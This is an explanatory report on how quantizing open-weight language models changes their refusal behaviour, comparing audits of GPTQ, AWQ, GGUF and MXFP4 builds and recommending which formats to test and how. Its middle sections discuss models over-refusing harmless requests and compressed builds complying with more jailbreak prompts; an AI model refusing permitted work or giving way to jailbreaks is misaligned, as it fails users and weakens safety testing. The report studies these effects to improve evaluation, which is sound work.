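# How quantizing model weights changes refusal behaviour, and how to test compressed models

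## What quantization changes in a model, and what refusal is

Quantization makes a language model smaller by storing its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, with fewer bits each. Developers usually train and release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, at 16 bits per weight. The copies that people run on laptops and phones usually have about four bits per weight and take up a little more than a quarter of the space.

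The main reason to quantize a model is to save memory. At 16 bits per weight, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small chat model from Meta, takes up 14.96 GiB (Kurt, 2026, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*). In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) needed five 80 GB graphics processors to run OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, at 16 bits, but only one at 3 bits. The 3-bit version was also about 3.25 times as fast, because a processor has to read the weights from memory again for every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates.

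Developers test the 16-bit model for safety, but many users then run a quantized copy, which the developer often did not make. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that a third party can make a 4-bit copy with a single command, and people usually check only its capability afterwards. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, also describes people screening the copy for quality first and testing its safety later, if at all. Levine, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Llamas on the Web*, counted 177,691 models on the sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026 in GGUF, the file format of the popular program llama.cpp, though not all are 4-bit.

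In this report, the *original* is the model at the precision in which its developer trained or released it. A *build* is one compressed copy, made by one tool with one set of settings.

### Rounding a group of weights

A quantization tool divides each matrix of weights into small groups, often of 32 or 64 weights, and quantizes each group separately. Suppose the weights in one group run from -0.30 to 0.45. Four bits can represent 16 levels. If the levels are evenly spaced, there are 15 gaps between them, so each gap is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05. The available values are then -0.30, -0.25, -0.20 and so on up to 0.45. The tool rounds a weight of 0.12 to 0.10, the nearest of these values.

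The file does not contain the number 0.10. It contains the number of the level, counted from zero, plus two numbers for the whole group: a scale *s* (the step) and an offset *m* (the lowest value). For a weight *w*, the tool computes the level *q*, and the software that runs the model later turns *q* back into a usable weight *ŵ*:

q = round((w − m) / s)

ŵ = s × q + m

Here q = round(0.42 / 0.05) = round(8.4) = 8, and ŵ = 0.05 × 8 − 0.30 = 0.10. The difference from the original weight, −0.02, is the *rounding error*. Every weight in the group has such an error, some positive and some negative, and none larger than 0.025, half a step. Nothing else about the model has to change. The build has the same layers in the same order, and its weights differ from the original's only by these small errors.

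The size of the rounding errors depends on the number of bits and on the other weights in the group. In Kurt's standard approximation, the errors are spread evenly over half a step in either direction, and each additional bit cuts their variance by a factor of about four. With eight bits, the step in the example shrinks to about 0.003, and the build stores 0.12 as roughly 0.1206. If a single weight of 1.20 joined the group, the range would double, the step would become 0.10, and every other weight in the group would be rounded more coarsely. Small groups limit that damage because an outlier affects only the weights in its own group.

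Smaller groups also take up more room, because every group needs its own scale and offset. With 16 bits for each, a group of 64 weights takes 64 × 4 + 16 + 16 = 288 bits, or 288 / 64 = 4.5 *bits per weight*. A group of 32 takes 32 × 4 + 32 = 160 bits, or 5.0 bits per weight. *MXCode* (2026) gives the general rule for formats with a shared scale: the bits for each value, plus the bits for the scale divided by the group size. Kaya's two builds, made with the Apple-oriented tool mlx-lm, are both called "4-bit" but use exactly 4.50 and 5.00 bits per weight. A model with eight billion weights therefore takes up 4.5 or 5.0 GB, against 16 GB for the original.

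### What each method minimises

**Round-to-nearest** rounds each weight separately to the closest level, as in the earlier example, and uses no example text. It is the default in mlx-lm, and it works well at eight bits but less reliably below that. Frantar and colleagues measured its effect on perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better). At four bits, it raised OPT-175B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.34 to 10.54. At three bits, perplexity rose to about 7,300, which makes the model useless. However, they used one set of levels for each entire row of a matrix, which is much coarser than using one for each group of 64 weights.

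**GPTQ**, proposed by Frantar and colleagues, tries to preserve each layer's output, which is the product of its weights *W* and its inputs *X*. It runs example text through the model, records the inputs that reach each layer, and looks for rounded weights *Ŵ* that minimise the squared difference between the original and new outputs, ‖WX − ŴX‖². It rounds the weights column by column, and after each column it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error so far. For example, if two weights of 0.12 from the group above always receive equal inputs, together they multiply the input by 0.24. Round-to-nearest stores both as 0.10, for a total of 0.20. GPTQ stores the first as 0.10, raises the second to 0.14 to recover the missing 0.02, and stores that as 0.15, for a total of 0.25. This moves the second weight further from its original value than round-to-nearest does, but brings the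 output closer to the original. On OPT-175B at four bits, GPTQ brought perplexity down to 8.37, almost the original model's score. The example text was 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each from C4, a collection of crawled web pages.

**AWQ** (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) builds on the fact that some inputs to a layer are much larger than others, so errors in the weights that multiply those inputs do the most harm. It multiplies these weights by a factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor, which would change nothing without rounding. With a factor of 2, the weight of 0.12 becomes 0.24, the build stores 0.25, and the effective weight is 0.125. The error falls from 0.02 to 0.005. This works only while the enlarged weights do not widen the range of their group, which limits how large the factor can be. On OPT-6.7B at three bits, Lin and colleagues got a perplexity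 of 11.92 with a factor of 2 and 12.36 with a factor of 4, against 23.54 for round-to-nearest. AWQ therefore searches for the factors that least change each layer's output on example text, which they took from pretraining data. Lin and colleagues argue that AWQ depends less on the choice of that text than GPTQ does, because it uses only the average size of each input.

**GGUF k-quants** are the llama.cpp formats that most personal computer users will encounter. The basic 4-bit type, Q4_K, packs 256 weights into a super-block of eight groups of 32. Each group has its own scale and minimum, which are also rounded, to six bits each, to save space. Modular's programming reference page *block_Q4_K* lists two 16-bit numbers, 12 bytes of six-bit scales and minimums, and 128 bytes of 4-bit values, for a total of 144 bytes per 256 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes the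 aim as keeping each stored value close to its original weight, after a step that works out how important the different weights are. Levine and colleagues note that nobody ever documented the design decisions behind these formats, and Kurt describes a process of GitHub discussions and informal benchmarks.

Q4_K is a storage type, but Q4_K_M, the name on many downloaded model files, is a recipe that mixes types of different precision, according to documentation on Mintlify. Kurt puts Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits per weight, while Kaya reports 5.00 for the Q4_K_M builds of two 3B models. The mixture probably explains the difference. Dividing a file's size in bits by the number of weights gives the true figure.

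**MXFP4** is a published standard of the Open Compute Project, an industry body for hardware designs. It belongs to a family of formats that *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023) defines, in which a block of numbers shares one scale and each number is that scale times its own small element. In MXFP4, a block has 32 four-bit elements and one eight-bit scale, so each weight takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits. Before scaling, its unevenly spaced levels are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. The scale has to be a power of two, and the tool derives it from the largest weight in the block by a fixed rule that *Cruella* (2026) sets out. For a block with the same range as the example, the rule gives a scale of 1/16. The weight of 0.12 becomes 0.125, but the largest weight, 0.45, becomes 0.375 because the top level is 6/16. Ordinary conversion to MXFP4 uses no example text and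 no search. Once the scale is set, the tool rounds each weight to the nearest level.

None of these objectives includes refusal. Some measure the distance between a weight and its stored value, and others measure the distance between layer outputs on general text, such as web pages from C4, rather than on conversations in which an assistant declines to help. This doesn't imply that refusal will change, but if it survives, that is because the quantized model is close to the original in general, since no step in the procedure measures it. Frantar and colleagues noted in 2022 that their own work had concentrated on the usual accuracy measures, and they called for a thorough study of how compression affects other properties, particularly bias.

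### Rounding after training and rounding during it

The methods described so far all start from trained weights, so they are called post-training quantization. They need little compute. Frantar and colleagues quantized OPT-175B in about four hours on one GPU, and smaller models take minutes.

In quantization-aware training, a developer instead rounds the weights during training so that the model adapts to the rounding errors. Rounding changes values in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and the developer has to substitute an approximation. The method also requires as much computation as a training run. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, say this is why most recent work on large models uses post-training methods.

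Some models are exceptions because their original version is already quantized. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company did their post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, with more than 90% of the weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. The larger model has 116.8 billion weights and fits in 60.8 GiB. Anyone who tests the released 4-bit file is therefore testing both the original model and the one people download. If somebody converts that file to another format, the converted model again differs from the original.

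Pruning, another kind of compression, deletes weights by setting them to zero or cutting out whole parts of the network, whereas quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. People sometimes apply both to the same model. Pruning introduces a different pattern of errors, so evidence about refusal in pruned models is at best indirect evidence about quantized ones.

### Refusal, compliance and over-refusal

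In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in large amounts of text. This does little to make it refuse requests, because it learns to produce whatever would plausibly come next in a document. Developers train it to refuse afterwards, along with the other behaviour expected of an assistant, using example conversations and then usually preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, trained on people's ratings, scores the replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference optimization uses pairs of a better and a worse reply instead of a scoring model. Kharinaev and colleagues mention both methods as ways to reduce harmful output, and raise the possibility that quantization alters the effects of this training.

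Refusal is therefore a learned behaviour, and a model can lose it while keeping most of its knowledge. Kharinaev and colleagues tested the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alongside an "uncensored" copy, in which refusal had been deliberately suppressed, both at 16-bit precision. Five linguists read the replies to 1,067 difficult prompts and labelled 90.59% of the ordinary model's replies safe, compared with 58.67% of the uncensored copy's. Both models had the same average score, 73.90, on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of whether a model can tell safe from unsafe conduct, although their scores in individual categories differed. A knowledge test, even one about safety, can therefore miss a large change in how a model responds to difficult prompts. Quantization is a much blunter change than deliberately suppressing refusal, and this comparison doesn't show whether it disturbs refusal in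 particular.

The usual measure of this behaviour is the *compliance rate*, the share of test requests that the model carries out. For harmful requests, papers often call it the attack success rate. The rate is rarely zero, even for unquantized models. Kaya gave the 16-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to keep a model from refusing, and it complied with 45.0% of them. Prompts that were easier to refuse would have given a much lower figure, so a compliance rate means little unless the reader knows which prompts were used.

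A reply that doesn't fully comply may be a refusal, partial compliance or no answer at all. Kaya counts partial compliance as compliance. Kharinaev and colleagues' linguists marked 6.28% of the replies from a 2-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as gibberish or repetition, compared with 0.69% for the original. A broken build could therefore, in principle, have a lower compliance rate on harmful requests without refusing more of them.

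*Over-refusal* is refusal of a harmless request. For example, someone asks how to kill a frozen program, and the model replies that it cannot help with violence. Models often do this even before quantization. The 16-bit versions of Kaya's three small models fully or partly refused between 17.2% and 26.0% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a test set for over-refusal.

When a build refuses fewer harmful requests, the developer's safety results describe a more cautious model than the one in use, and anyone who relies on those results is exposed to a risk they think they have ruled out. Refusing more harmless requests is also a failure, though it can seem less serious or even look like caution. A nurse who asks about the maximum dose of a painkiller, or a parent who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, needs the answer for safety. If the model has open weights, people who keep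 running into refusals can also download an uncensored copy.

Testing harmless requests also helps to interpret the compliance rate on harmful prompts. A model that refuses everything has a compliance rate of zero, but nobody would want it. A lower rate could mean that the build has become better at recognising harm or only that it refuses more readily, and its responses to harmless requests help distinguish the two. Kaya's 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original and also refused more harmless requests written in the same style.

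Audits have found some quantized builds that refuse more often than the original model, some that refuse less often, and some with no measurable change. Someone about to use or publish a 4-bit copy needs to know whether the developer's test results for the original still hold for that build.

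## Choosing a format from what audits have found

Researchers began testing compressed chat models for more than accuracy in 2024. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan et al., 2024) applied five compression methods to three models and scored the results on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. The 4-bit models scored about as well as the originals. The 3-bit models scored considerably worse, as did pruned models, even those that kept half their weights. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta et al., 2024) similarly found that quantization mostly left bias unchanged, while pruning soon made it worse.

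Someone who only needs a smaller file therefore has good reason to quantize a model instead of pruning it. However, neither study was mainly about refusal, and both used models that are now several generations old. The later audits measured refusals or harmful replies more directly, but they tested unpruned quantized models, so they are a poor guide to a model that has been both pruned and quantized.

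The later audits also disagree with each other. One found large losses of refusal in almost every AWQ and GPTQ build, while another found that 4-bit AWQ usually did no harm. The disagreement comes partly from real differences between models and probably also from how the audits made their comparisons.

### The safest method depends on the model

Kharinaev and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with AWQ, described in the previous section, and three other quantization methods. Like AWQ, QUIK rounds weights to evenly spaced levels, but it leaves the most important weights unrounded. AQLM and QUIP# round several weights together to the nearest entry in a list of allowed combinations, which makes them usable at two bits. The prompts were 1,067 English questions that GPT-4o had rated as likely to be declined on ethical grounds and people had then checked. The researchers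 used Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, to classify each reply as safe or unsafe, and its labels matched human labels 92% of the time.

| Build | Llama-3.1-8B, safe replies | Mistral-7B, safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 93.06% | 84.82% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.50% | 83.13% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.25% | 76.38% |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.44% | 79.48% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.03% | 77.88% |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.25% | 70.10% |

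QUIK was the best 4-bit method for Llama and the worst for Mistral. AWQ was the best for Mistral, but Llama lost 3.6 points with it. With this many prompts, chance could produce a difference of two or three points, so the smallest gaps in the table mean little. The reversal between the two models is much larger. Someone who had tested only Llama would have recommended QUIK for Mistral too, at a loss of more than eight points.

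The number of bits does not reliably predict safety either. The 2-bit AQLM build of Llama gave more safe replies than the 4-bit QUIP# build. These figures come from an early version of the audit, which covered 24 combinations of model, method and precision. A later version covers 66 quantized variants and, according to Kaya's summary, still finds no method that is consistently safest.

In this audit, a "safe" reply can be a refusal or a reasonable answer to a sensitive question. The figures therefore show how often a build produced something harmful, but not whether its safe replies were refusals or answers.

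### Ten builds that kept their quality and refused less

Kadadekar compared formats more widely, testing 51 combinations of model and format. The six models were Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. Forty of the combinations were GGUF files, from 16 bits per weight down to the 2-bit format Q2_K. The other eleven were 4-bit builds, five with AWQ and six with GPTQ. Kadadekar ran 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts on each combination. The safety prompts included 120 jailbreak prompts and 100 direct harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard list.

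Kadadekar looked for builds that would pass a quality check but fail a safety check, and found ten in which quality stayed roughly level or improved while refusal fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the ten were AWQ or GPTQ builds. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B had the largest drop, 68 points, while its score for matching reference texts rose by more than eight points. Refusal changed by no more than three points in any Q4_K_M build.

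This apparently decisive evidence for Q4_K_M compares results from two different measures. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which comes from Kadadekar's own research programme and has not been peer reviewed, gives the fuller account of the data. It reports two refusal rates for each build, one from a program that searches replies for about 15 typical refusal phrases and one from a judge model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, that reads the reply. The losses of 11 to 68 points come from the phrase search, whereas the three-point limit for Q4_K_M comes from the judge model.

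For the four smaller models, the two measures give these refusal rates:

| Model | Measure | Original | Q4_K_M | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | keywords | 93.6% | 90.5% | 31.8% | 25.5% |
| | judge | 100.0% | 99.5% | 62.6% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | keywords | 76.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| | judge | 100.0% | 100.0% | 77.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | keywords | 84.1% | 80.0% | 59.5% | 36.4% |
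| | judge | 91.8% | 90.5% | 75.5% | 62.3% |
| Phi-2 | keywords | 58.6% | 55.0% | no build | 3.2% |
| | judge | 70.0% | 72.7% | no build | 41.9% |

The Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.2-3B lost ten points by the keyword count but none by the judge's. The keyword program misses refusals in unexpected wording, which also exaggerates some of the AWQ and GPTQ losses. It found refusals in only 3.2% of the replies from Phi-2's GPTQ build, while the judge found them in 41.9%. By the judge's labels, the AWQ and GPTQ builds in the table lost between 16 and 44 points, still far more than the Q4_K_M builds. The formats therefore differ even when all builds are scored the same way, though by less than in the headline figures.

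The evidence is weaker for the three GGUF builds among the ten, which were Llama-3.2-1B at Q3_K_S, a 3-bit format, and Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B at Q2_K. Measured by keywords, each lost more than 11 points. On the judge rates in the technical report, they lost 3.6, 3.7 and 8.4 points, all below the ten points that Kadadekar required for a build to count. Kadadekar also had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 items. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that all ten builds stayed in the same category. If keywords decided the category in the first place, this check is weaker than it appears.

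### Did the originals and the builds run under the same conditions?

A loss of refusal can be attributed to quantization only if nothing else changed between the two runs. In Kadadekar's audit, the software also changed. The originals ran as GGUF files in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Hugging Face's Transformers library. For the two 7B models, the baseline was an 8-bit GGUF file rather than the 16-bit original.

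Changing software matters mainly because of the *chat template*, the markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its own reply should begin. Developers train models to refuse using conversations that contain these markers. Without them, a model may continue a request as if it were the start of a document, as it did in pretraining. Ollama normally adds the template automatically, but in Transformers the person writing the test script has to apply it.

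Banterhearts says that the AWQ and GPTQ builds received the same prompt templates as the GGUF files. That may well be true, but "prompt template" could mean either the wording of the test questions or the markers around them. Banterhearts' *Deployment safety notice*, the published description of the GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lists a template with markers for the user and the assistant, but its sample code sends the model a question without them. The sample code isn't the test script, so it doesn't show whether the tests used the markers.

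A difference in test conditions explains some of the results more easily than rounding does. The two 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-1B gained more than 8 points over the original on BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with a reference text. On ROUGE-L, which measures shared sequences of words, they gained 26 and 27 points. Rounding introduces errors, and it would be very surprising if those errors made the model so much better at several kinds of task. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) lists one set of runs as the source of the quality scores for the older GGUF files and another for the AWQ and GPTQ builds.

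Banterhearts instead attributes the rise in quality scores to the longer, more fluent text that a model writes when it stops refusing harmful requests. But according to Kadadekar's description of the tests, the quality scores came from tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code, not from harmful requests. The explanation could only work if the original model was refusing a large share of those ordinary tasks, which would also need explaining.

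Phi-2's responses also hint that the template was missing. The original model's refusals usually began with an apology. After GPTQ, the most common opening was the word "answer" followed by the first item of a numbered list. One would expect this from a model continuing a document, such as a worked solution in a textbook, but a damaged model could produce the same text.

The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B can be compared without a change of software, because both ran in Transformers. The judge found refusals in 75.5% of the AWQ build's replies and 62.3% of the GPTQ build's. If the conditions were the same for both, at least one build's refusal rate must differ from the original model's. So quantization probably changed refusal in this audit, but we can't tell from this comparison in which direction or by how much.

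The missing test is to load the 16-bit originals in Transformers and generate replies with the same script. This is simple to do, and Kadadekar had already loaded them there for a separate study of the models' internal activity. If the originals refused as often in Transformers as they did in Ollama, the large losses would stand. Until somebody runs that test, the AWQ and GPTQ figures are a reason to check such builds carefully, but they are a poor estimate of how much refusal the builds lose.

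This problem doesn't affect the GGUF results, because those builds and their baselines ran in the same program. This makes Q4_K_M the best-supported 4-bit format in the audit. Kaya also compared Q4_K_M builds of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with their originals inside llama.cpp, using different, harder prompts, and found no shift in either.

The harder prompts matter here because five of Kadadekar's six baselines refused at least 91.3% of the requests, according to the judge's labels. When a model refuses nearly everything, the test can't show it becoming more cautious, and a slight weakening may not change its answers. Kadadekar's tests also couldn't reliably detect a change in a single build unless it was about 18 points or more. The shifts were small in all six models, which makes a large hidden effect unlikely but doesn't prove that Q4_K_M leaves refusal unchanged.

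### Can a quality score replace a safety test?

Kadadekar mainly asked whether someone could skip the safety test when a build's quality looks good. For each model, he calculated the correlation between quality and safety scores across its builds. A quality score could replace a safety score only if the correlation had the same sign in every model, but all 36 pairings of a quality score with a safety score were positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others. For BERTScore and refusal, the correlation was positive in three models and negative in three.

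This result is less dramatic than "36 out of 36" makes it sound. If quality and refusal were unrelated, each model's correlation would be positive or negative by chance, and all six would agree only about 3% of the time, so unrelated scores would nearly always produce a split. The splits do support Kadadekar's conclusion, since an unrelated score can't stand in for a safety test. But each correlation rests on a handful of builds from one model, which Kadadekar acknowledges is too few to rule out a real but modest relationship.

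The ten builds with good quality and poor refusal are weaker evidence than they look, because the software changed for seven of them and the other three lost less than ten points on the judge's labels.

Other audits support the conclusion without those builds. When Kharinaev and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about supplied documents, the AWQ build's answers matched the documents slightly better than the original's, scoring 0.599 against 0.588, but its share of safe replies was 3.6 points lower. The QUIK build's score fell to 0.550, with no change in safety. Someone choosing between the two builds by this score would have picked the less safe one.

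So a good quality score is no reason to skip the safety test. A very bad score is still useful because it can reveal a broken build. Kaya made a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B but left it out of the study because it assigned very low probability to the original model's harmless replies. An unexpectedly good score also deserves attention, since the build and its original may have run under different conditions.

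### Nine models at six temperatures

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion about AWQ. They tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, using six temperatures for each. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, and at 1.0 it picks in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. They collected about 322,000 replies, or roughly 2,000 for each combination of model, format and temperature, and a panel of six models judged them.

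In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit build's attack success rate was the same as the original's or lower. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, a small model from Hugging Face, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. It also had the weakest safety before quantization. Prasad and Pal conclude that ordinary 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for models that already refuse reliably.

This rule for choosing a build needs some caution, because one weak model getting worse doesn't show that weak models generally get worse or that strong ones are safe. Kaya found shifts in opposite directions in two small models. A lower attack success rate can also come from over-refusal or incoherent replies.

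Temperature had a larger effect than quantization on how consistently the models behaved. At temperature 1.0, Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% in the most vulnerable case, even though average attack success changed only modestly. A model can therefore comply with about the same share of requests while giving different answers to the same request on different attempts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Llama-3.1-8B, whose share of flipped decisions rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at 1.0.

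Testing each prompt once can understate the risk in an application that lets users try again. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request one time in five. A single test has an 80% chance of recording a refusal, but a user who asks five times has about a 67% chance of getting at least one compliant reply, if the attempts are independent. Kadadekar and Kaya generated replies at temperature 0, so their results don't measure this risk.

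Prasad and Pal also checked whether quantization and high temperature together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, and found that they mostly don't. Their index of combined damage ranged from -0.195 to +0.045, where negative values mean less harm than the sum. A high temperature isn't a reason to avoid 4-bit builds, but users should test a build at the temperature their application will use.

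### Why the audits disagree

The audits tested different sets of models, but these overlap enough to show that the choice of models can't fully explain the differing results. Mistral-7B appears in two of the audits. Its AWQ build gave 1.7 points fewer safe replies in the audit by Kharinaev and colleagues, while in Kadadekar's its refusal rate fell by 15.9 points on the keyword count. The fall may have been even larger when measured by the judge. Kadadekar reports 56.8 points as the largest judged change in any AWQ build, and none of the smaller models changed by that much, so the figure presumably belongs to one of the two 7B models.

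Kadadekar and Kaya also both tested Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds had refusal rates more than 20 points below the original's, by the judge's labels. Kaya's default 4-bit build was more likely to refuse jailbreak prompts than the original run in the same software. The builds used different quantization methods, so their results needn't agree, but Kaya's result makes it hard to attribute the drop in refusals to a general weakness of this model at four bits.

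Several other differences could contribute:

- **Prompts.** Kadadekar mixed direct harmful requests with jailbreaks, and most of the originals refused nearly all of them. Kharinaev and colleagues used questions that a model might reasonably answer in part. A build can lose ground on one kind of prompt and not on another.
- **Tools and settings.** Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds used groups of 128 weights, while Q4_K uses groups of 32. Larger groups usually mean coarser rounding, so some of the gap between "GPTQ" and "Q4_K_M" may come from group size. Even the tool is uncertain for one build: Kadadekar names AutoGPTQ, but the published description of the Qwen2.5-1.5B build names a different program, gptqmodel.
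- **Measures.** For that same GPTQ build, refusal of AdvBench requests was 47% by keywords and 64% by the judge. Across all 220 harmful requests, the figures were 36.4% and 62.3%. All four are refusal rates for one file.
- **Baselines.** Kharinaev and colleagues used 16-bit originals throughout, and Prasad and Pal's three formats can all run in the same software. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ comparisons involved a change of program as well as a change of format.

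The baseline problem most likely explains why the losses in Kadadekar's audit are so large, since it affects exactly the builds that stand out. Kharinaev and colleagues' AWQ results, and most of Prasad and Pal's, suggest smaller effects. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports a noticeable rise in attack success after AWQ, but its AWQ tests also varied the sampling settings, unlike its tests of the other methods, so rounding may not be the only cause.

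None of this makes AWQ a safe default. The attack success rate against SmolLM3-3B nearly doubled, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.6 points in a comparison without the baseline problem. The change is probably small for most models, but it is large for a few, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to predict which ones. There is even less evidence on 4-bit GPTQ, because Prasad and Pal used GPTQ only at 8 bits and Kharinaev and colleagues didn't include it in their tests of Llama and Mistral.

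### Two and three bits

Below four bits, the usual problem is that the whole model deteriorates, and refusal becomes hard to measure. At Q2_K, Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell from 93.6% to 36.8% when measured by keywords, but the judge still counted 97.7% of the replies as refusals. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rate fell 50 points by keywords and 9 by the judge. Banterhearts suggests that some replies were too garbled to match the list of refusal phrases, and that the judge counted a failure to answer as a refusal.

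Neither number is much help in deciding whether to release the build, because a build that writes nonsense in reply to one request might produce a coherent harmful reply to a differently worded one. The judged results also differ between accounts of the audit. The largest change at Q2_K is 9.1 points in the technical report and 16.4 in Kadadekar's later paper.

Human labels show the change more clearly. Linguists working with Kharinaev and colleagues marked 7.36% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's replies as unsafe, and 13.45% of those from the 2-bit QUIP# build. They labelled gibberish separately, so the increase in unsafe replies was in addition to the increase in broken ones. According to the judge, AQLM, the more capable 2-bit method, lowered the share of safe replies by only 4.0 points on Llama but by 6.9 on Mistral.

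The evidence at three bits is mixed. By the judge's labels, Q3_K_S lowered the refusal rate by 3.6 points on Llama-3.2-1B, left it unchanged on the 3B version, and raised it by 8.2 points on Phi-2. Hong and colleagues had earlier found a general decline at three bits in older models. A 3-bit file may be acceptable for a particular model, but its user should expect to test both safety and ordinary usefulness before relying on it.

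Model size probably matters too. According to Kaya, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GGUF builds the opening of a compliant reply and found that failures at two bits were concentrated in the smallest models. Someone who can fit a given model only at two bits per weight might do better with a smaller model at four bits, although none of these audits compared the two directly.

### What is missing for larger models

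The figures given here from these recent audits cover models with at most eight billion weights, and Kadadekar warns against applying his results to models with 13 or 70 billion. This is a serious gap, because large models are the ones people most need to compress. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, and about 40 GB at 4.5 bits.

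Kharinaev and colleagues list earlier safety-related tests of quantized models of that size, including Llama-2-70B and Qwen-72B, but those tests used multiple-choice questions about ethics, bias or common misconceptions. Such questions can't replace a refusal test, because the uncensored copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored as well as the ordinary model on one multiple-choice test.

A 4-bit build of a large model needs its own refusal test, even if the same format worked well at three or eight billion weights. GPTQ left the perplexity of OPT-175B almost unchanged at four bits, which gives some reason for optimism about large models. If refusal depends on how close the compressed model is to the original overall, it should survive too. But good quality scores didn't guarantee unchanged refusal in small models, and it would be unwise to assume that they do in large ones.

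### What to choose, and what to test

Memory and software usually narrow the choice of format before safety is considered. GGUF files run in llama.cpp and Ollama, whereas the GPTQ build that Banterhearts published runs in Transformers and in vLLM, a program for serving models to many users. Where both kinds of software are available, AWQ and GPTQ save little memory compared with Q4_K_M. Banterhearts estimates the saving at 0.1 to 0.2 GB for models with fewer than three billion weights.

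If there is enough memory, an 8-bit build is the cautious choice. In Kadadekar's audit, the largest judged change for Q8_0 was 2.6 points, though only four models had a higher-precision original for comparison. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) also found that 8-bit quantization maintained safety, while 4-bit weights tended to reduce it.

For formats from Q4_K_M to Q8_0, the audits give little reason to use extra bits to protect refusal. Kadadekar recommends Q5_K_M as the more conservative choice because he rejected one Q4_K_M build and no Q5_K_M build. He rejected the Q4_K_M build of Phi-2 because its score on 50 questions about common misconceptions changed by 11 points. With so few questions, the audit couldn't reliably detect a change smaller than about 28 points. The largest change in judged refusal was 2.73 points for both Q4_K_M and Q5_K_M.

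If a model's developer released it in a 4-bit format, as with gpt-oss, the released file is the natural first choice because the developer's tests apply to it directly. That reason does not apply to an ordinary 16-bit model converted to MXFP4. In all three of Kaya's models, MXFP4 reproduced the original's harmless replies less faithfully than any other 4-bit format that worked.

The table assumes a model with up to about eight billion weights. For anything larger, every row below 16 bits needs a full test.

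| Format | What the audits support | What still needs a test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit file released by the developer | First choice for that model | Any conversion to another format |
| 8-bit, such as Q8_0 | First choice if it fits in memory | A short comparison with the original |
| Q6_K and Q5_K_M | Good choices; judged refusal changed by less than 3 points in Kadadekar's models | The same comparison, including harmless requests |
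| Q4_K_M | First choice at about four bits; small judged changes in Kadadekar's six models and no shift in two of Kaya's | Harder prompts, harmless requests and the temperature the application will use |
| AWQ, 4-bit | Reasonable candidate; Prasad and Pal found no increase in attack success in seven of nine models | A full comparison in the same software, especially for small models or those that already refuse poorly |
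| GPTQ, 4-bit | Too little well-controlled evidence to make it a first choice | A full comparison in the same software, after checking that the build works at all |
| Round-to-nearest, 4-bit, as in mlx-lm | Not a safe default; Kaya found shifts in two of three models | Both harmful and harmless requests, since refusal can move either way |
| MXFP4 conversion of a 16-bit model | Too little evidence to make it a first choice | A full test of refusal and quality |
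| 3-bit, such as Q3_K_S | Only if nothing larger fits | A full test, with incoherent replies counted separately |
| 2-bit, such as Q2_K | Avoid where refusal matters | A full test with people reading a sample of the replies |

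## Choosing the test prompts and running conditions

The same build can look safer, less safe or unchanged, depending on the prompts. Kaya ran the default 4-bit mlx-lm builds of three small models on several prompt sets and compared each build with its 16-bit original. The figures are shifts in percentage points.

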